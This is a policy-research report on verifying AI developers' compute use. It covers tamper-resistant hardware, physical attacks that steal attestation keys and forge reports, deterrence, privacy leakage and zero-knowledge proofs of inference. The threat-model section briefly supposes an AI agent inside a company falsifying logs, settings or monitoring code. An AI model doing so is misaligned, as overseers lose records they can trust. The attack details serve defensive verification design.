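Independent records of what agents did are useful only if nobody has altered the devices that made them. How well a device must resist tampering depends on who might want to falsify its records and what they control.

### Who might falsify the evidence

The parties below are in rough order of how much they control:

| Party | What it controls | How it could falsify evidence |
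|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer | Its own software on a rented machine | Exploit a flaw in the software that separates customers |
| Employee | Some administrator accounts, and perhaps a few minutes alone with a server | Edit logs or settings, or tamper with a few machines |
| AI agent inside the company | The accounts and tools the company gave it, often on many machines at once | Edit logs, settings or monitoring code |
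| Developer that owns the building | Every server, cable, repair and guard | All of the above, plus open machines at its leisure |
| State with influence over the chip maker | Everything its companies control, and possibly chip designs, factories and signing keys | Plant weaknesses before the chips are sold, or sign false reports with genuine keys |

The agent's place in this order is debatable. It may reach more machines than any one employee and can search for software flaws around the clock, but it needs a person's help to open a server. Unlike the others, the agent acts against the developer. If agents falsify the developer's logs, the developer has as much reason as the verifier to want records that software can't alter.

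Companies designed commercial confidential computing mainly for the top of this table. A bank renting a server worries about other customers and dishonest administrators, and relies on the cloud company's guards to keep intruders away from the hardware. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that the technology's threat models (the lists of attacks it is meant to withstand) have always excluded physical attacks.

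Checks on internal use must resist tampering by the fourth party, and sometimes the fifth. The developer controls access to the building and employs the guards. Gloria Z adds that a company must solve many of the same problems to sell a private AI service, but gains little from making the service withstand extreme adversaries. Customers' demand for privacy therefore gives companies a reason to build only part of the security that a verifier needs.

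### What physical access makes possible

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on processors used for confidential computing. Keysight says the equipment for the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, costs $50 to $1,000. The third, TEE.fail, also cost under $1,000 and worked on the latest Intel and AMD technology for confidential virtual machines, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The researchers extracted the processors' secret keys for signing attestation reports. GPU attestation depends on the CPU's report, so they could also defeat NVIDIA's protection and run AI jobs outside it.

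*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at a company that builds on this technology, reports that the TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes. The researchers forged an attestation report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust.

Suppose the developer with 10,000 chips keeps them in 1,250 servers. If the verifier has a list of every server's identity, the developer can use each stolen key to impersonate only one server, so it would need a key for every server it wanted to misreport. Hiding 100 chips would take 13 keys, or a little over three hours at 15 minutes per key. Stealing all 1,250 keys would take about 13 days of continuous work, not counting preparation. Neither the time nor the money would deter a company that spends millions of dollars a week on computing.

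Both manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for the same reason, AMD plans no mitigation. According to the forum post, no software update can fix the weakness, so it will last as long as the hardware does.

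That position is less rigid in practice. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that when academics reported a different flaw that also required physical access, AMD again said it was outside the threat model but released mitigations from December 2025. After the TEE.fail researchers built a bot that issued fake reports signed with a genuine key, Intel updated its lists of revoked certificates. But revocation depends on someone announcing the theft, so if a developer quietly extracted keys from its own servers, those keys would stay valid.

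Some attacks don't require opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw that let whoever controlled a server's start-up firmware read protected memory and forge reports. AMD's threat model covers this attack, because it assumes that the cloud company controls that firmware and might abuse it.

### Proving who holds the machine

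An attestation report shows what a machine is running but not whose building it is in, so a report from a well-guarded data centre can look the same as one from an attacker's laboratory. To fill this gap, Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) have drafted a standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. It defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A verifier can match this statement to the machine's identity in the attestation report.

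This reassures a cloud customer, who wants to know that the machine belongs to Google and not to a thief. It is much less useful for checking internal use, because the named owner is the party under suspicion. It could still help when the developer rents its chips, since the cloud company would sign the statement and would have less reason to tamper. The draft also allows someone other than the owner to sign, so an inspector could examine a server in person and issue the statement.

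An inspector's statement would soon be out of date, though. Intel's software treats these statements as valid for five years by default, and somebody could open the server the day after the visit. Bronk and colleagues recommend keeping the period short. To rely on the statement between visits, the verifier also needs a way to tell whether anyone has tampered with the machine.

### Seals and enclosures

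A tamper-evident seal leaves a mark that an inspector can find if someone opens a server, but it doesn't stop them from opening it. Nuclear inspectors have long combined seals with cameras, and most data centres already have cameras. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adapting existing methods to AI servers would take 2–10 person-years and could produce something usable within one to three years. They warn that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to do so across a large share of a data centre without anyone noticing.

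A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors in its walls that detect damage and trigger the device to erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. It needs a battery because an attacker could otherwise cut the power before breaking in. IBM and a company called Private Machines already sell such enclosures for small security processors. Four of their products hold the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of these four, although researchers did break an older IBM device.

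AI chips are much harder to enclose. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let air or liquid carry that heat out through its walls without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools. Opening the enclosure for routine repairs would also weaken the protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so that the rest can keep working when a few fail.

The developer's promises concern what its chips have done, so tamper-evident seals may be enough. If a seal showed that someone had broken into a server, the verifier would stop trusting the server's past reports and investigate. Stopping forbidden work before it happens requires an enclosure that reacts to tampering, because the work may be finished by the time an inspector finds a broken seal.

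### Keys that nobody stores

Manufacturing gives each chip a unique pattern of tiny variations in its material. A physically unclonable function (PUF) measures these variations and converts them into a secret key. The chip recreates the key for each use, so there is no stored copy for an attacker to find when the chip is off. Chips already use PUFs to protect their secrets.

The same idea could protect an enclosure. If the device derives its key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the walls, cutting the mesh changes the key, and the device can no longer sign valid reports. This needs no battery, but recreating the key may take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks unless faster sensors back it up. The key is also briefly exposed inside the chip each time the chip uses it.

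The technique could also make the verifier less dependent on the manufacturer. Today Intel, AMD and NVIDIA put the secret keys into their chips and certify them. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a key can, in principle, produce valid reports for software that never ran, even without a chip. If a chip derived its key from its own material, the manufacturer would not need to create the key or keep a copy. Someone would still have to record which public key belonged to which chip, and could record a false one.

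### Open designs and secured readings

Trusting the manufacturer is a problem when verifying internal use, because the manufacturer may not be independent of the developer. NVIDIA is a separate company from the developers it supplies, but they are also its best customers. Google designs its own TPUs, and if it also controls their certificates, it would be certifying the evidence about its own internal use.

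Open hardware designs let outsiders look for deliberate weaknesses. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square publish designs for security components, and some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. But a public design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and manufacturing remains largely opaque. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a programme to build fully open secure processors, in which the signing device alone is a four-year project. According to the paper, trustworthy hardware of this kind is years away.

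Telemetry also needs protection, because a chip's own readings pass through the developer's software. The sensor and a small signing processor would sit inside the enclosure, so that each reading is signed before it leaves. A sensor outside the enclosure is less secure because the developer could feed it a false signal. Power is a good measurement to start with because it is hard to falsify without physically modifying the equipment. An early prototype of the design below uses detailed power readings. If the system combined several independent readings, the developer would have to falsify all of them consistently.

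### FlexHEG

Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) combines these defences. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The processor observes what the AI chip does, checks it against a rule and signs a certificate if the work complies. The enclosure protects both chips from tampering. The check happens on the device, so the developer's code and data don't have to leave it.

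The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than the AI chip it checks. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing units, and a processor with about 1/192 of the GPU's power could recheck the work of one unit at a time. A small chip is easier to inspect, and its designers can publish the plans without revealing the AI chip's secrets. Inspectors could compare the plans with scans of randomly chosen chips. A more cautious design would use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept only results that at least two of them produced.

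In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component called an interlock. The interlock encrypts outgoing data so that the guarantee processor can control which other chips may read it. It can also keep a running count of operations. Each chip would label its outgoing data with a list of every chip that contributed to it and the operations each performed.

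This list would expose a kind of false report that simple accounting would miss. Suppose the developer says that 80% of its chips are serving customers and 20% are training, but all of them are working on one training run. The training chips' lists would include the operations performed by the supposed customer chips. The same method would connect chips that produce attempts for reinforcement learning to the chips that train on those attempts, which a power meter can't do. The method would miss attempts that the developer discarded without sending them to the training chips, and these could be a large share of the work.

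Petrie and Aarne compare several places to put the guarantee logic:

| Where the logic runs | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the AI chip | Hardest to bypass | By their estimate, 3.7–7.9 years before such chips replace older ones in frontier work |
| A replacement network card | Other companies could develop it and add it to existing servers | Sees traffic between servers, but not exchanges among chips within one |
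| Firmware on existing components | No new hardware | Needs the manufacturers' help and relies on their existing security |
| Software on the server's CPU | Quickest to deploy | Inherits the weaknesses of confidential computing |

They favour the network card for a first version. Any large job spread across many servers has to send data through such cards, and Amazon already replaces the standard cards in NVIDIA's racks with its own and uses its network cards as a security boundary. But in NVIDIA's newer racks, 72 GPUs exchange data over separate links that bypass the cards, so a card can't see that traffic. This matters for internal use because many experiments and research agents would fit in one rack. The card could also read the GPUs' memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks outside devices from doing so.

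No complete FlexHEG system exists. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10–40 person-years, and they wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027.

### Can rival states trust the same chip?

FlexHEG's designers hope that parties who distrust each other can trust one small device because its design is open and its enclosure is strong. Cankaya calls mutual trust in silicon between rival nations "borderline impossible" and recommends that researchers give trying to establish it a much lower priority.

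A factory can alter a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. In nuclear arms control, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides could trust. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A network tap for an AI data centre needs more complicated electronics.

Cankaya would instead extend the principle of the tap design to the whole system, so that each side trusts only its own devices. Both sides would need to inspect only simple parts with no computing ability, such as the optical splitters. If either side doubted a part, it could immediately remove it and take it to a laboratory. People and sensors would watch the rest, tracking who enters the building and which devices each visitor touches, and checking for unusual radio signals or sounds. Guards and inspectors could be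 bribed or threatened, so Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably break the best enclosures available today, though they find it hard to estimate what each break-in would cost. They also warn that a state that helped design the system could plant weaknesses that would be very hard to guard against, and they would add random inspections and intelligence work. Cankaya accepts seals and PUFs as useful extra layers. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level attackers as an open research challenge.

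Whether a hardened chip can ever replace most of the monitoring is still disputed. Between rival states, Cankaya has the stronger argument for now, since proponents of hardened chips agree that current enclosures would probably fail. But his own design has not yet faced a serious attack, and it requires a government to let a rival's equipment and inspectors into its most sensitive buildings.

A regulator checking a company has an easier task, because the company can't call on an intelligence agency and a large tampering operation would need many people to keep quiet. Petrie and Aarne consider software in a trusted execution environment insecure against a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the machine, but they think it may be enough for domestic regulation. They wrote this before TEE.fail showed how cheap the attack could be, so seals and surprise inspections now look necessary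 for such a scheme.

### Deterring a cheater who must not be caught

Perfect hardware would be unnecessary if the prover feared exposure enough. The developer in the example is a covert adversary, which will break the rule only if it can still look compliant. Cankaya uses a simple condition, drawn from work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, for when such a party will be deterred:

Chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

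Suppose secretly exceeding the cap is worth $50 million to the developer, and exposure would cost it $1 billion in fines, lost customers and legal trouble. Cheating would then lose the developer money on average if the chance of detection were above 5%.

Weak checks can add up to a strong deterrent. If three independent checks each have a 10% chance of catching a violation in a given month, together they have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³). If the violation continues for a year, the chance rises to 98%. The verifier only has to catch the attacker once, so it doesn't need to stop every attack as an ordinary defender does.

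Surprise inspections work in the same way. If inspectors choose servers at random and always recognise tampering, their chance of finding at least one altered server among the 1,250 is:

| Work the developer hides | Servers it must alter | Chance with 30 inspected | Chance with 300 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | 13 | 27% | 97% |
| 2,000 chips | 250 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

A developer could try to hide the altered servers from the inspectors by reporting them as lost or broken, which might work for 13 servers but not for 250.

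The yearly figure of 98% assumes that the chance of detection each month is independent of the other months. But a developer can buy the same equipment as the verifier, practise on it in private and attack only when it has a method that works, so it may escape detection every month. Cankaya replies that the method would have to defeat every layer at the same time, using weaknesses that public testing had not already found and fixed.

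Deterrence also depends on how the cheater sees the stakes. A government that expects a secret lead in AI to decide a war may be willing to accept any penalty. Companies can misjudge the odds of being caught. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests, although any of them could have exposed the scheme. Finally, deterrence assumes that whoever cheats will suffer the penalty. An AI agent that falsifies its records may not care what happens to the company afterwards, so the verifier needs defences that prevent agents from cheating.

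### Telling faults from cheating

Deterrence works only if the verifier can act on the anomalies it finds, but most of them will be accidents. A hash mismatch could come from a hidden job, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. A developer that knows the verifier will accept malfunction as an explanation has little reason to fear being caught.

If 0.5% of seals break by accident in the earlier example of a 300-server inspection, inspectors should expect one or two broken seals if the developer is honest, and four or five if it has altered 13 servers. But an honest developer would have three or more in about one inspection out of five, so three broken seals would justify a closer look but would be poor grounds for accusing a company of fraud.

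Repairs make this harder because someone could easily use one as cover for tampering. According to Petrie and Aarne, Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, the developer would have about five interruptions a day. If one in ten required someone to open a server, technicians would break about 200 seals a year for legitimate repairs. The verifier would have to supervise those repairs or check the servers afterwards.

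Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system before they rely on it, to learn which false alarms are normal and what causes them. They would also agree in advance on a procedure for investigating anomalies. At each stage the prover would disclose more, until the evidence pointed clearly to either an error or deliberate cheating. For the broken seals, the prover might first share the repair log, then the camera footage, and finally the server itself for laboratory examination.

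The two sides could also agree on a normal rate of faults and investigate only when faults exceed it. Setting the rate too low would subject an honest developer to constant investigations, while setting it too high would let a dishonest one cheat without triggering an investigation. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

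## Privacy, trade secrets and fear of remote control

Taking one of the developer's servers to a laboratory for investigation exposes everything stored on it. Routine checks disclose less, but still give the verifier information that the developer, its staff and its customers would rather keep private. Anyone who expects that information to leak, or suspects that the checks could become a means of control, has good reason to refuse verification altogether.

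### What each party could lose

Users could lose the privacy of their conversations, because their requests run on the same chips and travel over the same cables as the developer's work. The greatest risk to employees is the usage log, which records who launched each job. A manager could use it to rank researchers, or to work out who had seen a run that a whistleblower later reported. Developers could lose their model weights, which a thief could use immediately, and their code and research plans, which are far smaller and easier to smuggle out. States that depend on imported chips could lose control of them if someone abroad can track them or switch them off.

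| Mechanism | What the verifier sees | What it could infer | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage log | Names, projects, hours | Research priorities, release dates, individuals' working habits | A competitor, or the employer |
| Attestation | Hashes of software and weights, firmware versions | When a model changed, which machines have known flaws | A hacker choosing targets |
| Telemetry | Power, memory use, temperature | Size of models and training runs, possibly some text | Anyone who obtains detailed readings |
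| Network taps and re-runs | Hashes, plus the full content of sampled records if people inspect them | Anything in those records | A dishonest inspector |
| Location checks and registries | Where chips are and who owns them | A company's or country's computing capacity | A hostile state planning sanctions or sabotage |
| AI inspectors | Short verdicts | A few facts per session | A verifier that asks too many questions |

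Some of this exposure is easy to reduce. The developer could replace employees' names in the log with random codes and keep the list matching codes to names. The verifier would still see that one person launched 40 experiments, but would have to ask the developer for the name and give a reason.

Records reveal more when combined. A verifier that knows how many chips the developer has, and sees that 2,000 of them have worked on a single run for three weeks, can guess the scale of the next model long before its release, which is information competitors and investors would pay for.

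### Readings that give away text

A mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of weights, called experts, and selects a few of them to process each token. A record of these selections contains no words, so it could be mistaken for harmless performance data. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder to guess the text from the selections alone. On 32-token passages from the web, its first guess was correct for 91.2% of tokens. A simpler decoder that considered each token separately got 63.1% right.

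So much text survives because the model's expert choices can carry far more information than it takes to identify a token. Nuriyev and Kulp used gpt-oss-20b, which chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose four, so each layer's choice can carry up to 15.1 bits. Some choices are much more common than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp put the upper limit for all 24 layers at about 206 bits per token. Picking one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. Many of the 206 bits repeat one another or reflect the surrounding text, but that still leaves ample room for the token's identity.

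The conditions favoured the attacker. The decoder learned from 100 million tokens of text paired with the same model's choices in every layer. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether it would work on another model or with some layers missing, and they haven't established how well it handles long passages. They also had the choices from the start. An earlier attack, MoEcho (Ding and colleagues, 2025), had inferred such choices from a GPU's performance counters, and Nuriyev and Kulp consider power draw another plausible source but did not try it. Adding random errors to the recorded choices made the decoder less accurate but did not defeat it.

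They conclude that companies should protect these records as carefully as the text itself. A verifier should also avoid collecting more detail than it needs. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well with far fewer power readings a second. A slower meter should reveal less about content, but it isn't clear how slow it must be to protect the text completely. The verifier could also keep the raw readings in the developer's building and take away only the label "training" or "inference".

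A model's features leak more easily than text does. At two bytes per weight, 800 GB of memory in use suggests a model with no more than 400 billion weights. The delays in Monfared and colleagues' timed puzzles would give a similar clue.

### Limiting what the verifier learns

If a developer commits to its log by giving the verifier hashes of the entries, the verifier could recover many of them by guessing. For example, if a field can only contain "capabilities" or "other", the verifier can hash both words and see which one matches. The standard remedy is for the developer to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and to keep that number secret until the entry is checked. The developer can also hash the entries separately and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets it reveal one entry and prove that it belongs to the committed log without revealing the others.

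Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the verifier chooses its questions well. For example, the verifier could ask whether the developer's largest training run was above a certain size, choosing each threshold based on the previous answer. Ten answers would be enough to place the run in one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) size ranges. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing on the questions beforehand and limiting how often the verifier may ask them.

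**Inspection inside the building.** Cankaya's guarded computers keep the sampled records on the developer's premises, but the developer has to worry that they might secretly send data out, especially if the verifier supplied them. If their only outgoing line carried 1,000 bits a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years, but leaking a one-page description of a new training method, at about 32,000 bits, would take 32 seconds. A slow line therefore protects weights much better than ideas, and a line that carries only a few bits per verdict would be safer still.

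**Records of each disclosure.** Shiina and colleagues argue that even outputs in a restricted format may reveal more than intended, so users should be able to see exactly what left the protected area. In their demonstration, an agent had leaked a user's secret, and the user wanted the company to investigate without learning the secret. A second agent examined the conversation inside the protected area and wrote a report that explained the cause without revealing the secret. The system recorded the report before sending it to the company, so the user could check it too. A developer could demand the same record of everything an inspector sends to the verifier.

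Shiina and colleagues concede that a company could still hide information in an innocent-looking disclosure, so the approach works best when the company wants to protect its reputation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the statement might be that the model behind a certain commitment produced a certain answer. The prover turns the calculation into a huge set of equations in whole numbers and commits to all the values in them. Random challenges combine these equations into a few that the verifier can check quickly. A false step anywhere in the calculation would almost certainly make the check fail. Extra random numbers mask the values that the prover has to reveal.

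Until recently this was far too slow for large models. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that such proofs slowed inference by several orders of magnitude. Two systems released in November have brought the cost down considerably. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that proofs of this kind could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a system that checks every step of a model's answer but isn't zero-knowledge. The table compares them with the older zkLLM, using a measurement from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which appeared in March:

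| System | Model tested | Proving time | Multiple of ordinary inference | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | – | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request | 72–94 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41–50 | No |

The multiples aren't directly comparable. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead relative to a fast commercial-style set-up on eight H100s, while Solberg's baseline was a purpose-built inference program.

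Proving everything would still take far too much compute. Proofs need 72 times as much as inference, so the developer with 10,000 chips would need another 720,000. Proving a random sample would take much less. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so it could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes. As with re-runs, the developer would have to commit to its records before learning which ones the verifier had chosen.

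The alternatives that need the least computation disclose more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a method in which the prover commits to the values inside the model and reveals those along a small part of the calculation. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, but each check exposes some of the model's weights and gives a weaker guarantee. Sable's proofs also leak information, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model. If the verifier checked 3,200 requests a day, as in Cankaya's estimate for CPU re-runs, it would reach that number in six days. Sable in its current form therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

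### What the proofs leave out

FlashProve and Sable prove calculations in whole numbers, while developers normally run models with rounded decimals, so the two versions sometimes choose different words. In Solberg's tests, Sable's most likely next token differed from the ordinary model's at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve the mismatch was 6.8% or 9.4%, depending on the text. The developer could avoid the problem by running the whole-number version all the time. Solberg shows that this is practical. Sable's version produced text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when serving 32 requests at once, and slightly faster when serving one.

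By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a passage. An optional setting covers every token of an answer but applies a looser test. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of words, and that a reply cut short would still pass as a shorter reply.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove the ordinary calculation by checking random parts of it. At the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the work and still pass. That is enough to catch a company that swaps in a much cheaper model, which is the main purpose. Lowering the share a company could skip to 10% would make proving take 6.6 times as much work. Song also identifies a leak in systems that prove a whole-number version of the calculation. An honest company will occasionally be unable to produce a proof because the whole-number version disagrees with the ordinary one.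 Whether this happens depends on hidden values inside the model, so the failures reveal information after enough requests.

These systems have a more basic gap for internal use, because they hide the model but not the prompts and answers. They serve customers, who already know what they asked and what they received, but a research agent's prompts and answers may contain exactly what the developer wants to protect. The proof would have to hide that text too, and a second proof would have to show something useful about it, such as that it contains no new training code. Song adds that a proof shows only that the company holds a valid record of the calculation, not which chip performed it, so it can't rule out undeclared work on other chips.

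Training is much harder to prove than inference because every step adds a backward pass and a weight update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training*, a proposal for international agreements, argues that proofs of training must add less than 10% to the cost of a run to make economic sense.

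Liang and colleagues prove a property of the finished model rather than of the training process. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't tune the weights to the test. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts. For a model with 13 billion weights, the measured parts of the calculation took 131 seconds to prove. This method could help enforce a limit on the capability of internal models without exposing their weights, though the verifier would still need evidence that the tested model was the one in use. It wouldn't reveal how much compute went into training.

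### Who still has to be trusted

Each of these techniques shifts trust from one party to another, or to code. Song notes that with attestation, the verifier relies on the chip maker's keys and firmware instead of the developer's word. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with this approach.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't need a trusted chip, but both sides have to trust the mathematics and the software. Anthropic and its collaborators used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides what it should. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the developers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. People still have to compare them, and the program that creates the proofs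 has no formal check.

A mistake in that code's checking program could let the developer prove something false, and a mistake in its proving program could leak the developer's weights. Anthropic is also one of the companies whose internal AI use a verifier might want to check. This is less of a worry than it would be with secret software, because anyone can inspect the published code and write another checking program.

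### The fear of a hidden off-switch

In the summer of 2025, shortly after the United States allowed NVIDIA to resume exporting its H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the regulators were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoors.

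NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber Jr., set out the company's position that August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a built-in means of disabling chips would help hackers, create a flaw that owners couldn't remove, and give customers a reason to distrust American technology. CPO Magazine read the post as addressed to American lawmakers at least as much as to China, since some of them wanted mandatory tracking.

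NVIDIA's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could read them using stored keys, a system known as key escrow. According to NVIDIA, researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the mere existence of a government backdoor undermined users' confidence.

The precedent is a strong argument against any scheme in which a third party keeps keys to private data. Attestation doesn't need such keys, because a chip's attestation key signs reports and can't decrypt the owner's files. The manufacturer's certifying key is a similar single point of failure, but a thief could only use it to forge reports, not to read the data on the chips or shut them down.

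Offline licences are much closer to what NVIDIA describes. If each licence lasts 30 days and the renewal dates are spread evenly, a government that stopped issuing licences would disable about 333 of the developer's 10,000 chips every day. A hacker who took down the licensing system could do the same. This objection applies directly to Congressman Foster's planned licensing bill. The Chip Security Act's location checks, as proposed, would only report chips' locations.

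NVIDIA itself accepts monitoring software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. A developer that agrees to let a verifier check a public promise has given that consent. NVIDIA has since made its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for foreign neoclouds, which is harder to reconcile with the post's defense of "optional software features, controlled by the user". Although the tool is not a secret backdoor and NVIDIA doesn't present it as a way to disable chips, a government that worried about tracking in 2025 is unlikely to find a compulsory location tool reassuring.

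### Verification without control

Supporters of verification reply that a device can monitor a chip without being able to control it. A power meter clamped around a cable can't stop the server, and the owner can unclamp it. An optical splitter is just as passive. Either side can remove this kind of equipment, which also addresses NVIDIA's complaint about permanent flaws. Network taps are a less clear case because the part that overwrites packet headers has to handle the traffic itself, so a fault there could cut a pod off from the rest of the data centre.

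Gloria Z calls the erosion of privacy in the name of AI governance "one of the worst failure modes", but suspects that privacy and verification don't really conflict. A regulator could check that every request passes through approved safety filters and logging software without collecting the conversations. Attestation can also protect the developer from the verifier, because the developer can refuse to send data to an inspector's program that has been unexpectedly updated. If the developer is free to refuse, that would make it harder for a government to expand a check on training into a search of users' conversations.

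These replies are more persuasive about the devices than about the rules that governments might attach to them. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips demand certificates from one another. If they did, the manufacturer could stop a cluster by revoking the certificates, even if no chip had a built-in off-switch. A law that allowed only chips with a valid report to operate would have the same effect. An importing state would therefore want a say in who can revoke certificates and a guarantee that its chips keep running during a dispute. But that guarantee would also give a cheating developer time to finish its work.

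## Readiness, cost and the alternative of human auditors

Guarantees about who may switch chips off only matter once there is equipment to install, and much of what a verifier would need still exists only as laboratory work or proposals. Where nobody has published an estimate of how long a mechanism will take to be ready, the table below uses the scale in Ansari's September taxonomy, if it applies. On that scale, "near-term" means roughly two to three years and "requires R&D" means five to ten.

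| Mechanism | Stage | Largest test or use | Hardware change | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | In commercial use | More than 100,000 GPUs | None on recent NVIDIA chips | None if the owner cooperates |
| Attestation of a server's software | In commercial use | Private chatbot services | None on an H100 or later | None |
| Usage log with an outside audit | Job records in commercial use; audited disclosure designed only | None for the full scheme | None | No estimate |
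| Workload certificates for a whole cluster | Limited software version | None on a whole cluster | Firmware updates, possibly newer racks | 5–10 years |
| Workload classification | Tested in a laboratory | One eight-GPU server | None, or a clamp-on power probe | 2–3 years to resist disguises |
| Re-running inference | Tested in a laboratory; rack pilot in progress | A few open-weight models | Separate computers and storage | No estimate |
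| Network taps | Designed only; rack pilot in progress | Partial simulation at 39 megabits a second | Taps on every boundary cable | No estimate |
| Memory wipes | Tested in a laboratory | A few H200 chips | Possibly separate disks | No estimate |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Tested in a laboratory | A model with 400 billion weights | None | Depends on cost |
| AI inspectors | Tested in a laboratory | Code for 21 papers | Protected GPUs to run the inspector | No estimate |
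| Tamper-evident seals for AI servers | Used in nuclear inspections; not yet adapted | None on AI servers | Seals and cameras | 1–3 years |
| FlexHEG | Designed only, apart from an early partial prototype | No complete system | New chips, or replacement network cards | 3.7–7.9 years if built into new chips |
| Tamper-proof compute meter | Designed only | None | New chips | 5.5–8 years |

### When "deployable" isn't ready

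In an April taxonomy, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. In a September taxonomy, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing models after training, and found that 15 of them rely on technology that a major provider already uses.

That sounds much more advanced than the August assessment by IFP, the Washington think tank, that no AI verification technology was mature, but the two measure different things. Ansari explains that the top rating covers only whether the technology is available, and assesses separately how well it resists cheating. None of the 20 mechanisms in the September paper is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. IFP's assessment is the better guide for a verifier who suspects the developer, because such a verifier needs mechanisms that work without the developer's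 goodwill.

Several of the April ratings also conflict with other evidence:

- **Physical inspection.** Ansari rates it as currently deployable. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider audits that could rule out serious deception infeasible for now. At the top level, these would combine short-notice inspections with attestation, continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample hardware. Inspectors can visit a data centre today, but a visit alone proves much less.
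- **Attestation for several GPUs.** The taxonomy says that NVIDIA's confidential computing doesn't support jobs on more than one GPU. NVIDIA now offers this for whole servers and, in its newest generation, racks. Large jobs across many servers remain a problem, so the low rating for attesting to frontier training runs still seems fair.
- **Location checks.** The April rating is "near-term", but cooperative owners already use NVIDIA's tool for this.
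- **Disguised training.** Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against evasion. Rahman and Tajdari have since published tests against 20 families of disguises, some of which worked well.

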